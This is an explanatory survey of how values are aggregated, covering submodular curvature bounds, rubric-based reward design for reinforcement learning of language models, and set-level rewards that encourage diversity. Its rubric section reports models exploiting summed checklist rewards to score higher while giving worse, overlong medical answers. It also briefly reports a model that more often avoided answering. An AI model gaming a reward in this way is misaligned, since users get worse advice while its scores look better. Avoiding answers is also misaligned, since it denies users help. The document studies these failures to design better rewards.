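For submodular functions, a single number called the curvature limits how far the sum of separate values can be from the truth. Compare what an item j is worth alone, v(j), with what it adds to a bundle of all the other items. The curvature κ is the largest proportion of its separate value that any item loses in this way:

κ = 1 − the smallest value, over all items j, of (marginal value of j given all other items) / v(j)

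Additive functions have a curvature of 0. The two guidebooks have a curvature of 1, because the second adds nothing to the first.

Iyer, Jegelka and Bilmes (2013), in *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions*, prove that every bundle S satisfies

(1 − κ) × (sum of separate values in S) ≤ v(S) ≤ sum of separate values in S

Both limits follow from adding the items of S one at a time, so that v(S) is the sum of their marginal values. Because returns diminish, each item adds at most its value alone, and at least what it would add to all the other items together. By the definition of κ, that smaller amount is at least (1 − κ) times the item's value alone. Summing these bounds over the items of S gives the upper and lower limits.

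If no item ever loses more than 20% of its separate value, κ is at most 0.2, and adding separate values overstates a bundle by at most 25%. Picking the k items with the highest separate values then gets at least 80% of the best value, because their separate values have the largest possible sum and the items together are worth at least 80% of it. Greedy picking has a better guarantee, which rises from 1 − 1/e to (1 − e^(−κ))/κ, or 91% when κ is 0.2.

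The limit is tighter for small bundles. Iyer and colleagues show that the sum of separate values is at most

k / (1 + (k − 1)(1 − κ))

times the true value of a bundle of k items. With κ at 0.2, a bundle of two is overstated by at most 11%. With κ at 1 the factor is k, which matches the 1/k loss from choosing ten guidebooks. They also give an example for every level of curvature in which no additive score that stays at or above the true values can do better.

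Separate scores can also be useful when they are somewhat noisy. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) considers available values that differ from those of a submodular function by a proportion of up to ε. Choosing the k items with the highest separate scores still gets at least (1 − κ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))² of the best value, where κ is the curvature. For a curvature of 0.2 and errors of up to 5%, the guarantee is 65%.

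Choosing items by their separate scores can work well even when curvature is high. *A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity* gives the example of a bundle whose value is the square root of the number of items in it. A hundred items are worth 1 each and 10 together, so their sum overstates the value tenfold. The last item adds only 0.05, which puts the curvature at 0.95. Yet any choice of k items is as good as any other, and squaring the values removes the interaction completely.

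Calculating the curvature for n items takes 2n + 1 values: the value of each item alone, of all items together, and of all items except each one in turn. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) shows that curvature also affects how well a model can learn a person's values from comparisons. But these results require diminishing returns, so they don't apply when items are complements.

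### Values that are almost additive

A more general result covers both complements and substitutes. Suppose the empty bundle is worth 0 and, whenever two bundles have no items in common, their value together differs from the sum of their separate values by at most ε. Kalton and Roberts proved in 1983 that some additive score is then within a fixed multiple of ε of every bundle's value, and that the multiple does not depend on the number of items. By comparison, building a bundle of a thousand items one at a time takes 999 additions, each of which could be off by ε, so adding up those errors only gives a bound of 999ε.

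Their proof gave a multiple of 44.5, which later work reduced to 38.8. *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) lowered it to about 18.7. The smallest multiple that always works is still unknown, but an example in *Approximate modularity* (Gnacik, Guzik and Kania, 2020) shows that it is at least 3.

In the proofs, M is the largest error that remains after subtracting the closest additive score from the value function. One can find a collection of bundles whose errors are all close to +M, cut them into pieces, and reassemble the pieces into fewer bundles. No bundle can have an error above M, so the smaller collection must have a lower total error. Each cut or join changes the total by at most ε, so the total can fall far enough only if M is at most a fixed multiple of ε.

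Feige and colleagues study a stricter condition that also covers overlapping bundles. It requires v(S) + v(T) to be within ε of the value of their union plus the value of their intersection. If the score may also include a constant, the multiple of ε that bounds its error is at least 1 and below 12.65.

For submodular functions they find that it is exactly ½, using the price lists from the definition of XOS functions. Every submodular function v has an additive price list g that never exceeds v and agrees with it on the set of all items. For any set S, with "rest" denoting the items outside S, the condition implies that v(S) + v(rest) is at most ε above v(all items), which equals g(S) + g(rest). Since v(rest) is at least g(rest), v(S) is at most g(S) + ε. The true value therefore lies between g(S) and g(S) + ε, so adding the constant ε/2 to g leaves an error of at most ε/2.

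These theorems show that a close additive score exists, though finding it from a limited number of questions can be harder. They require ε to hold for large bundles as well as for pairs of items, and small interactions can accumulate. Suppose twenty items are worth 1 each, and every pair in a bundle adds another 0.01. Two separate bundles of ten are worth 10.45 each, or 20.9 in total, but all twenty items together are worth 21.9. The difference of 1 is a hundred times the interaction between any two items, because joining the bundles creates a hundred new pairs.

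## Criteria that must hold together: weighted sums in rubric rewards

If someone needs an ambulance, an answer that covers everything on a medical checklist except telling them to call one is worth little. A reward that adds up the criteria would still give that answer nearly full marks. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models on such sums and measured how much it helps to combine the same criteria in other ways.

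### Turning a checklist into a reward

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended it to medical and scientific questions that need more than a right-or-wrong check. They collected about 20,000 prompts in each field, and a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model then checked each criterion separately, and the reward was a normalised weighted sum:

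reward = (total weight of the criteria the response meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. But the weights don't guarantee that a response that meets the essential criteria will outscore one that doesn't. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, two important ones and two optional ones, with a total weight of 3.0. A response that meets everything except the essential criterion scores 2.0/3.0, or 67%, while one that meets only the essential criterion and one important one scores 1.7/3.0, or 57%.

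Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic alternative, in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. They conclude that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle". A single rating, though, doesn't show how the judge combined the criteria.

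Their rubric guidelines also call for criteria that a judge can check in isolation. This makes judging easier, but the aggregation rule must then account for any dependence between criteria.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the effect of the weighted sum on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The medical rubrics typically had around 30 criteria, and a judge model checked each one separately. The researchers ran training for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step, and repeated it with three random seeds.

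DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different model from the training judge, scored the medical answers on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training. These test whether the response makes the right decision for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts agree with those of individual physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

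Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it along the way, most of the drop came within the first 50 steps, as appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

The trained model also wrote about four times as much. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. According to one of them, a wordy emergency referral could distract the user from seeking care.

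The researchers also had judges compare pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66%, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. Mahmoud and colleagues had reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and blamed rubrics that leave out important ways to fail. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests another explanation, that the sum lets a response make up for a missed decision with easier points.

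### What the sum rewards

Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Both changes were smaller than the effect of paraphrasing the answer, which added 1.1 points. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice and still receive a higher reward if it mentioned one more checklist item.

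The formula explains why. Let pᵢ be the probability that a response meets criterion i, which has weight wᵢ, and let W be the total weight. The expected reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / W

Raising pᵢ by one percentage point adds 0.01 × wᵢ/W to the expected reward, whatever the other probabilities are. If their weights are equal, a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water add the same reward, although the reminder is much easier for the model to produce. The reward therefore doesn't focus training on the difficult decision.

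Other explanations fared worse when the researchers tested them on the smaller model:

- **Length.** Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.
- **Weights.** Tripling the weights of critical criteria and removing the weights of duplicates and formatting criteria left appropriateness at 25.3.
- **The judge.** GPT-5.6-luna ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A judge from the same family as the training judge also found a loss, though of 8 points instead of 28.
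- **Drift from the starting model.** A strong penalty on moving away from the untrained model kept appropriateness at 49.3. But coverage rose only to 28.4, so the penalty worked mainly by preventing the model from learning.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model directly on responses released with the training dataset, without reinforcement learning. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as with their best reward. The dataset's creators had chosen each response because it had the highest rubric score of six. This suggests a rubric score can be good enough for choosing among a few responses and still fail when reinforcement learning optimises it for hundreds of steps.

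### Why grouping changes the incentive

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria hold. One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, with a total weight of 233, become four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
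| Possible causes | 118 |
| Examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

A language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which states what makes a response fail regardless of what else it contains. For the emergency group, a response fails if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

Grouping makes criteria complements, and a grouped rubric is in effect a simple bidding language for stating them. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the probability of earning a group's weight is the product of their probabilities. For a group of three with total weight w, the expected contribution to the reward is

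w × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ / W

Raising p₁ by one percentage point now adds 0.01 × w × p₂ × p₃ / W. The gain from improving one criterion is proportional to the chance that all the others in its group hold.

Suppose three criteria have weight 1 each, and the model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. If the reward adds the criteria separately, a one-percentage-point improvement in any of them raises the expected reward by 0.01. If they form a group with weight 3 that counts only when all three are met, the same improvement adds 0.024 for the hard criterion (0.01 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.9) but only 0.005 for an easy one (0.01 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.2), a 4.5-fold difference. With the group, improving the easy criteria adds nothing if the model never meets the hard one.

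The edit test supports this reasoning. With the original criteria in groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3 points instead of +7.3). With the failure clauses added, a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. But deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2 points with the failure clauses and 0.8 without them, because a group that has already failed for another reason has no more credit to lose.

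### How much of the loss grouping recovers

The researchers trained the smaller model again with several versions of the reward. All of them started from the same medical criteria:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one holistic rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
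| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovers about a third of the 28-point loss, and a holistic rating of the same criteria recovers 38%. This is strong evidence that the aggregation rule causes part of the problem. Partial credit within groups works about as well as strict conjunction, so the results don't show that strict conjunction is the best rule. None of the better rewards gives any criterion a separate share.

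Most of the loss remains under every version. ProRubric's answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, partly because the reward still adds up the groups. In the car accident example, a response that fails the emergency group but passes the other three still gets 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. The two judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's medical answers were better than the untrained model's.

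Another result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the separate sum, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was likely. Still, the result shows that missing criteria and the aggregation rule both matter, since correcting both worked better than correcting either alone.

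Grouping also works well with a moderate penalty on drifting from the untrained model. With this penalty, grouping scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the separate sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

The pattern is less uniform outside medicine. To compare fields, the researchers scored appropriateness on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition. Training on separate sums reduced this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. When judging without a rubric, both judges strongly preferred the trained model in writing and also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured the trained model in 99% of pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna favoured the untrained one in 90%.

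The kind of criterion may explain some of this. Many medical criteria only require a response to mention something, which the model can do easily. Scientific criteria more often require a derivation or a specific result, and naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers. Correct material that nobody had asked for still raised the summed reward, by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. In science, grouping the original criteria or rating them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups.

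When people want breadth, a sum may describe their values better. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the research literature, the separate sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. ProRubric tended to leave out niche cases that the other model listed.

### Gates, vetoes and prerequisites

A group treats its criteria symmetrically, but many dependencies run in only one direction. Advice to call an ambulance is useful without an explanation of the possible causes, but the explanation is of little use without that advice.

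Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, handle this with a gate. They label criteria as essential or additional and compute

reward = gate × (weighted sum of all scores)

The gate is 0 if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, and 1 otherwise. Additional criteria therefore count only when the essential ones hold. On questions about images, this method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than training only on answers that a program can check. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

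A veto does the same for things a response must not do. In *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also trains models on images, some criteria describe pitfalls such as common hallucinations. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and the other criteria.

Many dependencies involve only a few criteria. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of credit for using evidence, which a response shouldn't earn in full if its facts are wrong. Likewise, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, draws a graph of such dependencies for each rubric before training. The judge first scores every criterion separately from 0 to 1. GEAR then multiplies each criterion's score by one factor for each prerequisite:

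factor = q + (1 − q) × λ

Here q is the prerequisite's own adjusted score, and λ is the share of credit that the criterion keeps when the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

Suppose a response scores 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.3 for getting its facts right, which is a strong prerequisite for the evidence criterion. The factor is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the evidence criterion counts as 0.40 instead of 0.9. A strict gate that treated 0.3 as a failure would count it as 0.

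Lv and colleagues compared three aggregation rules using the same rubrics, training data and judge. Averaged over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with strict gates and 72.6 with GEAR. Results with a Llama model were similar. GEAR also beat the plain sum under HealthBench's official scoring, 61.5 to 55.2 averaged over both models, even though that scoring is itself a weighted sum. These benchmarks measure something close to coverage, but people who compared 250 pairs of responses also preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties.

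The gains depend on having the right dependencies. When the researchers rewired the graph at random, the HealthBench score fell from GEAR's 62.9 to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. They also tried writing each prerequisite into the text of the criterion and then adding scores as usual, which moves the interaction inside a single criterion, as in the item "the wine suits the dish". Averaged over all benchmarks and both models, this produced just over half of GEAR's improvement.

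GEAR can only reduce a criterion's credit when something else is missing, so it cannot represent substitutes. If two criteria require the same content in different words, a response that includes it earns both weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies 11% of its medical criteria as duplicates. Grouping cannot represent substitutes either, because it requires both criteria to hold when one would be enough.

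### The cost of requiring everything

Giving credit only when every criterion in a group is met makes a reward more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge correctly recognises each satisfied criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors. A response that meets every criterion in a group of eight passes 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and one that meets every criterion in a group of 32 passes 19% of the time. With a plain sum, both responses would receive 95% of the credit on average, and one mistake would remove only one criterion's weight.

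This may be why strict gates did worse than the plain sum in Lv and colleagues' experiment. In a sample of cases labeled by people, strict gates kept only 23% of the credit deserved by criteria whose prerequisites held, while GEAR kept 65%. ProRubric partly avoids the problem because its judge reads a group's description and gives one verdict, so it doesn't multiply many separate verdicts.

Conjunction also gives the model less to learn from. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward that is equal for all of them provides no training signal. If each response has a 5% chance of passing, all responses in a set of eight fail 66% of the time. With ProRubric's criteria in a single group, all responses received the same reward in 63% to 66% of the sampled sets. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups of criteria, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

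Group size therefore involves a trade-off. Large groups leave fewer chances to offset a failure with successes elsewhere, but small ones provide more frequent feedback and limit the damage from a wrong verdict. That damage also depends on the group's weight. In the car accident example, the group for possible causes holds half the total weight, so one misjudged requirement there could halve the reward of an otherwise perfect response.

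### Transforming scores before adding them

Another approach keeps the sum but transforms each score first. With graded scores, this can make severe failures lower the sum by more and further improvement on a good score raise it by less. It cannot help if the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, because replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers only changes the criterion's weight and adds a constant.

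Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow the idea of diminishing returns from economics. They set an acceptable level τ for a score r. In the version that worked best, the transformed score is

- 2 × (r − τ) if r is at or below τ
- log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. Both responses total 2. If τ is 0 and only the harmlessness score is transformed, as in the experiment, the totals become 1.0 and 1.7, so the second response ranks higher.

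Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with this reward and compared it with one trained on the plain sum. A judge model preferred the first model's responses on harmlessness in 75% of comparisons that had a winner, and on helpfulness in 52%. The steeper penalty below τ mattered more than the diminishing returns above it. Without that penalty, the model became much less helpful because it more often avoided answering.

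The log-sigmoid transformation makes a sum of scores behave more like a requirement to meet every criterion. Suppose the sigmoid function σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)) converts each score to the probability that a response is acceptable in one respect. The reward log σ(r₁) + log σ(r₂) then ranks responses by the product of the two probabilities, just as logarithms did for accuracy and clarity. If acceptability in one respect is independent of acceptability in the other, this product is the probability that the response is acceptable in both. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have the same sum as 0.55 and 0.55, but their product is 0.18 rather than 0.30, so the transformed sum ranks the more balanced response higher.

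A small increase in r raises the transformed score by 1 − σ(r) times that increase. The gain per unit of r is 0.8 where the probability σ(r) is 0.2, but only 0.1 where it is 0.9. This gain does not depend on the other scores, as it would in a product. A model that fails on several criteria can therefore still learn by improving on one, whereas a strict conjunction would give it no feedback. But it is rewarded for that improvement even when its other failures make the response useless.

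### Correcting the judge's scores

Some aggregation methods instead address the problem that a judge's scores are imperfect evidence of which criteria a response meets. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the judge's score for a criterion is positive if the judge leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no", and is further from zero when the judge is more confident. Judges are more confident about some criteria than others, so equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. A response that scores 20, −5 and −5 totals 10 and beats one that scores 5, 5 and −5, which totals 5 but meets two criteria instead of one.

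Fan and colleagues solve this by clipping extreme scores. For each prompt, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster and take the median of each, c₋ and c₊. They then raise scores below c₋ to c₋ and lower scores above c₊ to c₊. If these limits are −5 and 5, the totals in the example become −5 and 5, which puts the responses in the right order.

Training with the clipped sum raised a Mistral model's score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while training with the unclipped sum raised it to 45.8. But clipping keeps the additive assumption. Fan and colleagues count a ranking as correct if responses that meet more criteria come first, so by their measure an answer that misses only the essential criterion should still rank above one that misses two minor ones.

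*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from educational testing. It treats each criterion like an exam question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. A response of overall quality z passes a criterion with probability F(a × (z − b)), where F is an S-shaped curve. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior assumption about how quality varies.

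Whether this differs from a weighted sum depends on the curve. With a logistic curve, the method still ranks responses by a weighted sum, because the verdicts affect the estimate of z only through the total discrimination of the criteria passed. With the normal curve that Yazdani and colleagues chose, the criteria's difficulty also affects the estimate, and two responses that pass equally many criteria can receive different rewards.

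For Qwen3.5-4B, training with this reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with the weighted sum. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. All three models also gave shorter responses. But the method assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality, and it uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate that quality more accurately. Passing another criterion always raises the reward, so the method cannot express that a person wants two criteria only together. Yazdani and colleagues measured success by the share of criteria met. This measure is similar to the coverage score in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which rose while the medical answers became less appropriate.

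## Responses and steps scored one at a time

The reward experiments with rubrics concerned single responses. But a reward can score every response correctly and still train a model that serves people poorly when they read several responses, because the worth of each depends on the others. The same problem arises with the steps of an agent's task and the turns of a conversation.

### Why separate scores favour repetition

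Suppose someone asks for drafts of a wedding toast and will use only one. There is a 60% chance that this person likes formal toasts and a 40% chance that they like playful ones, and the model cannot tell which. If the model writes a formal draft with probability q, the average reward for a draft scored on its own is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model to write only formal drafts. Two formal drafts will please the person 60% of the time, while one draft of each kind always includes one they like. Drafts of the same kind are substitutes, because a second one adds nothing.

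Rewarding the pair would change what the model learns. If it samples two drafts independently, the chance that at least one suits the person is

0.6 × (1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4 × (1 − q²)

This peaks at 76% when q is 0.6, so the best policy now mixes the two styles.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary training narrows a model's answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward model that scored each response separately. On a benchmark that counts how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, the model's average fell from 5.28 to 2.08. They also asked a larger Llama model four times to suggest one shop for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time. Each answer is reasonable, but the last three give the user no new information.

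### When one success is enough

Researchers in mathematics and coding often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.3, one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of two succeeds 51% of the time, and at least one of three succeeds 66%. The k-th attempt adds p × (1 − p)^(k−1) to the chance of success, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. Under pass@k, attempts are therefore substitutes with diminishing returns.

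Extra attempts add even less when they are correlated. Suppose a model solves half of all problems with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the other half. One attempt still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but two succeed only 42% of the time, and the success rate can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts. If every attempt is a copy of the first, pass@k stays at 30%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw more than k samples and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that contain a success. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, give the standard formula for M samples, c of them correct:

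1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from M. With three correct answers among ten samples, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 53%.

Pass@k assumes that a person or program can recognise the successful attempt. A program can often do this for code, and a person choosing a toast can do it by reading the drafts.

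### Giving a reward to a set

Set-level reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for whole sets of responses. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, describe a general procedure:

1. Sample N responses to a prompt.
2. Form subsets of n responses, using either all possible subsets or a random selection.
3. Score each subset as a whole.
4. Subtract a baseline, the average score of the subsets.
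5. Give each response the average result of the subsets that contain it.

A standard algorithm such as GRPO then uses this credit to update the model.

For example, suppose a model suggests four names for a bakery: one good name twice, another good name once, and an unusable one. Let a pair's score be the number of different good names in it. The six possible pairs score 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.33. Here is each name's credit under this procedure and two others, always after subtracting the average:

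| Name | Scored separately | Averaged over pairs | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name, first copy | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Repeated name, second copy | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Other good name | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Unusable name | −0.75 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

Separate scoring encourages all the good names equally, while averaging over pairs encourages only the name that the model suggested once. This difference depends on the pair's score not being the sum of two separate scores. If it were, each name's credit would be exactly two-thirds of its credit under separate scoring, and the procedure would change nothing important.

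In the simplest form of set-level learning, every response in a set gets the same credit. This is noisy, because an unusable name gets credit whenever it appears with good ones. Averaging over many subsets reduces the noise, and Orney and colleagues prove that the average resulting update still points in the direction that raises the expected set score.

A response's leave-one-out credit is the amount the set's score would fall if that response were removed, which is its marginal value given all the others. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses it to reward variety when a model rewrites training examples, and counts only rewrites that still do the task. This method can give exact duplicates too little credit. In the table, removing either copy of the repeated name doesn't lower the score, so both copies get no credit, the same as the unusable name, even though removing both would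 deprive the user of a good option.

If a set of n responses scores 1 when any response is correct, its expected score is pass@n, and Orney and colleagues derive the exact credit for each response. A correct response gets (1 − p)^n and an incorrect one gets −p × (1 − p)^(n−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With n at 8, a correct response gets 0.66 when the model succeeds 5% of the time, but only 0.004 when it succeeds half the time. Scoring each response separately would give 0.95 and 0.5. Training on pass@n therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, but it never rewards a failed attempt for trying something new.

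### Methods that reward variety

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, gives each response a separate reward, calculated by multiplying its quality score by the share of the other sampled responses that differ from it in meaning. In the bakery example, each copy of the repeated name differs from two of the three other names, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score, while the other good name keeps its full score.

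Trained this way, the smaller Llama model gave 5.49 distinct answers on average, slightly more than before training and far more than the 2.08 it gave with GRPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares single answers with those of a reference model, was also higher, at 55.2% compared with 48.7% for GRPO. With DARLING, the 70-billion-parameter model gave 4.26 distinct answers, compared with 2.31 for GRPO, and had a win rate of 80.4%, compared with 73.3%.

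Still, DARLING's product does not measure the value of a set of responses. If all eight sampled responses contain the same good answer, each gets a reward of zero, even though a user would value the first copy in full.

Poly-EPO scores whole subsets of responses by multiplying their average correctness by their variety, which is the number of different reasoning strategies divided by n. A program checks the answers, and a small language model groups the responses by strategy. An incorrect response can earn positive credit if it adds a new strategy to sets that also contain correct responses.

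Orney and colleagues compared this product with the more common approach of adding a bonus for variety to each response's reward. If the bonus has weight λ and the model succeeds a fraction p of the time, a wrong answer gets positive credit only if its variety score, between 0 and 1, exceeds the average by at least p/λ. When λ is 0.5, this is impossible once the model succeeds more than half the time. The product has no such cut-off, because novel wrong answers can get credit for the success of the correct responses around them.

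The Poly-EPO experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% on new problems. Models trained with GRPO, with or without the added bonus, scored below the base model when given about 32 or more attempts per problem. The number of different strategies among correct answers fell during GRPO training, stayed flat with the bonus and rose with Poly-EPO. The bonus and Poly-EPO used the same groups of strategies, so the difference between them comes from how each method turned those groups into a reward.

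The Poly-EPO score is better suited to exploration than to describing what a user wants. A set of four correct answers that all use the same strategy scores 1 × ¼ = 0.25, while a set of two correct and two wrong answers that use four different strategies scores ½ × 1 = 0.5. A user who cannot check the answers would prefer the first set.

### Sets that a model uses or writes itself

*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of attempts by how well the model can use them. The model makes several attempts at a problem, then reads a subset of them and writes a final answer. The subset's score is the share of final answers written from it that are correct, and each attempt gets the average credit of the subsets it belongs to. This method needs no separate measure of variety. Attempts can also complement each other, for instance if two incomplete solutions contain different halves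 of a proof.

With the same training compute, SPIRAL needed up to 11 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same pass@k. When the models repeatedly combined attempts into new ones, SPIRAL scored up to 13.5% higher. The two methods performed about equally well when the model reasoned longer in a single attempt or when a majority vote decided the final answer. SPIRAL's advantage appeared mainly when the models used several attempts in ways similar to its training.

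All these methods sample their responses independently. In the toast example, this limits two drafts to a 76% chance of success, whereas a model that writes both drafts in one response can include one of each kind and always succeed.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to reason once and then list K different answers. Its reward is the number of listed answers that appear in a reference set, and an additional format reward discourages duplicates. When there is only one correct answer, the first reward is 1 if the list contains it and 0 otherwise, as in pass@K.

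One experiment compared a Qwen3-8B model trained to give three answers with one trained to give a single answer and sampled three times. On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the three-answer model gave 27% more correct answers and used 43% fewer tokens. On programming problems, it gave 38% more correct answers, and its first answer was right 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the single-answer model. On the medical cases, however, its first diagnosis was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. The list format may explain this difference, because the single-answer model also dropped to 42% when asked for three diagnoses at once.

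None of these methods learns its set score from people's judgments of whole sets. DARLING uses a learned reward model to score single responses, and uses human annotations only on whether two responses mean the same thing. The other three rely mainly on answers that a program can check. This works when a set's purpose is clear, such as including a correct diagnosis. For a set of toasts or holiday plans, the developer must guess how much variety the person wants and which differences matter. A model could instead learn the set score from people's comparisons of whole sets.

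### Choosing from what the model already writes

Another option is to leave the reward alone and choose a varied set after sampling. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) draws a large pool of responses and selects from it with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of good but dissimilar items. An embedding model represents the meaning of each response as a vector. For two responses with qualities q₁ and q₂, and similarity c between 0 and 1, the pair's score is

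q₁ × q₂ × (1 − c²)

Two responses that each have a quality of 1 and a similarity of 0.95 to each other score 0.10 together. Replacing one of them with a response that has a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3 to the other raises the score to 0.46.

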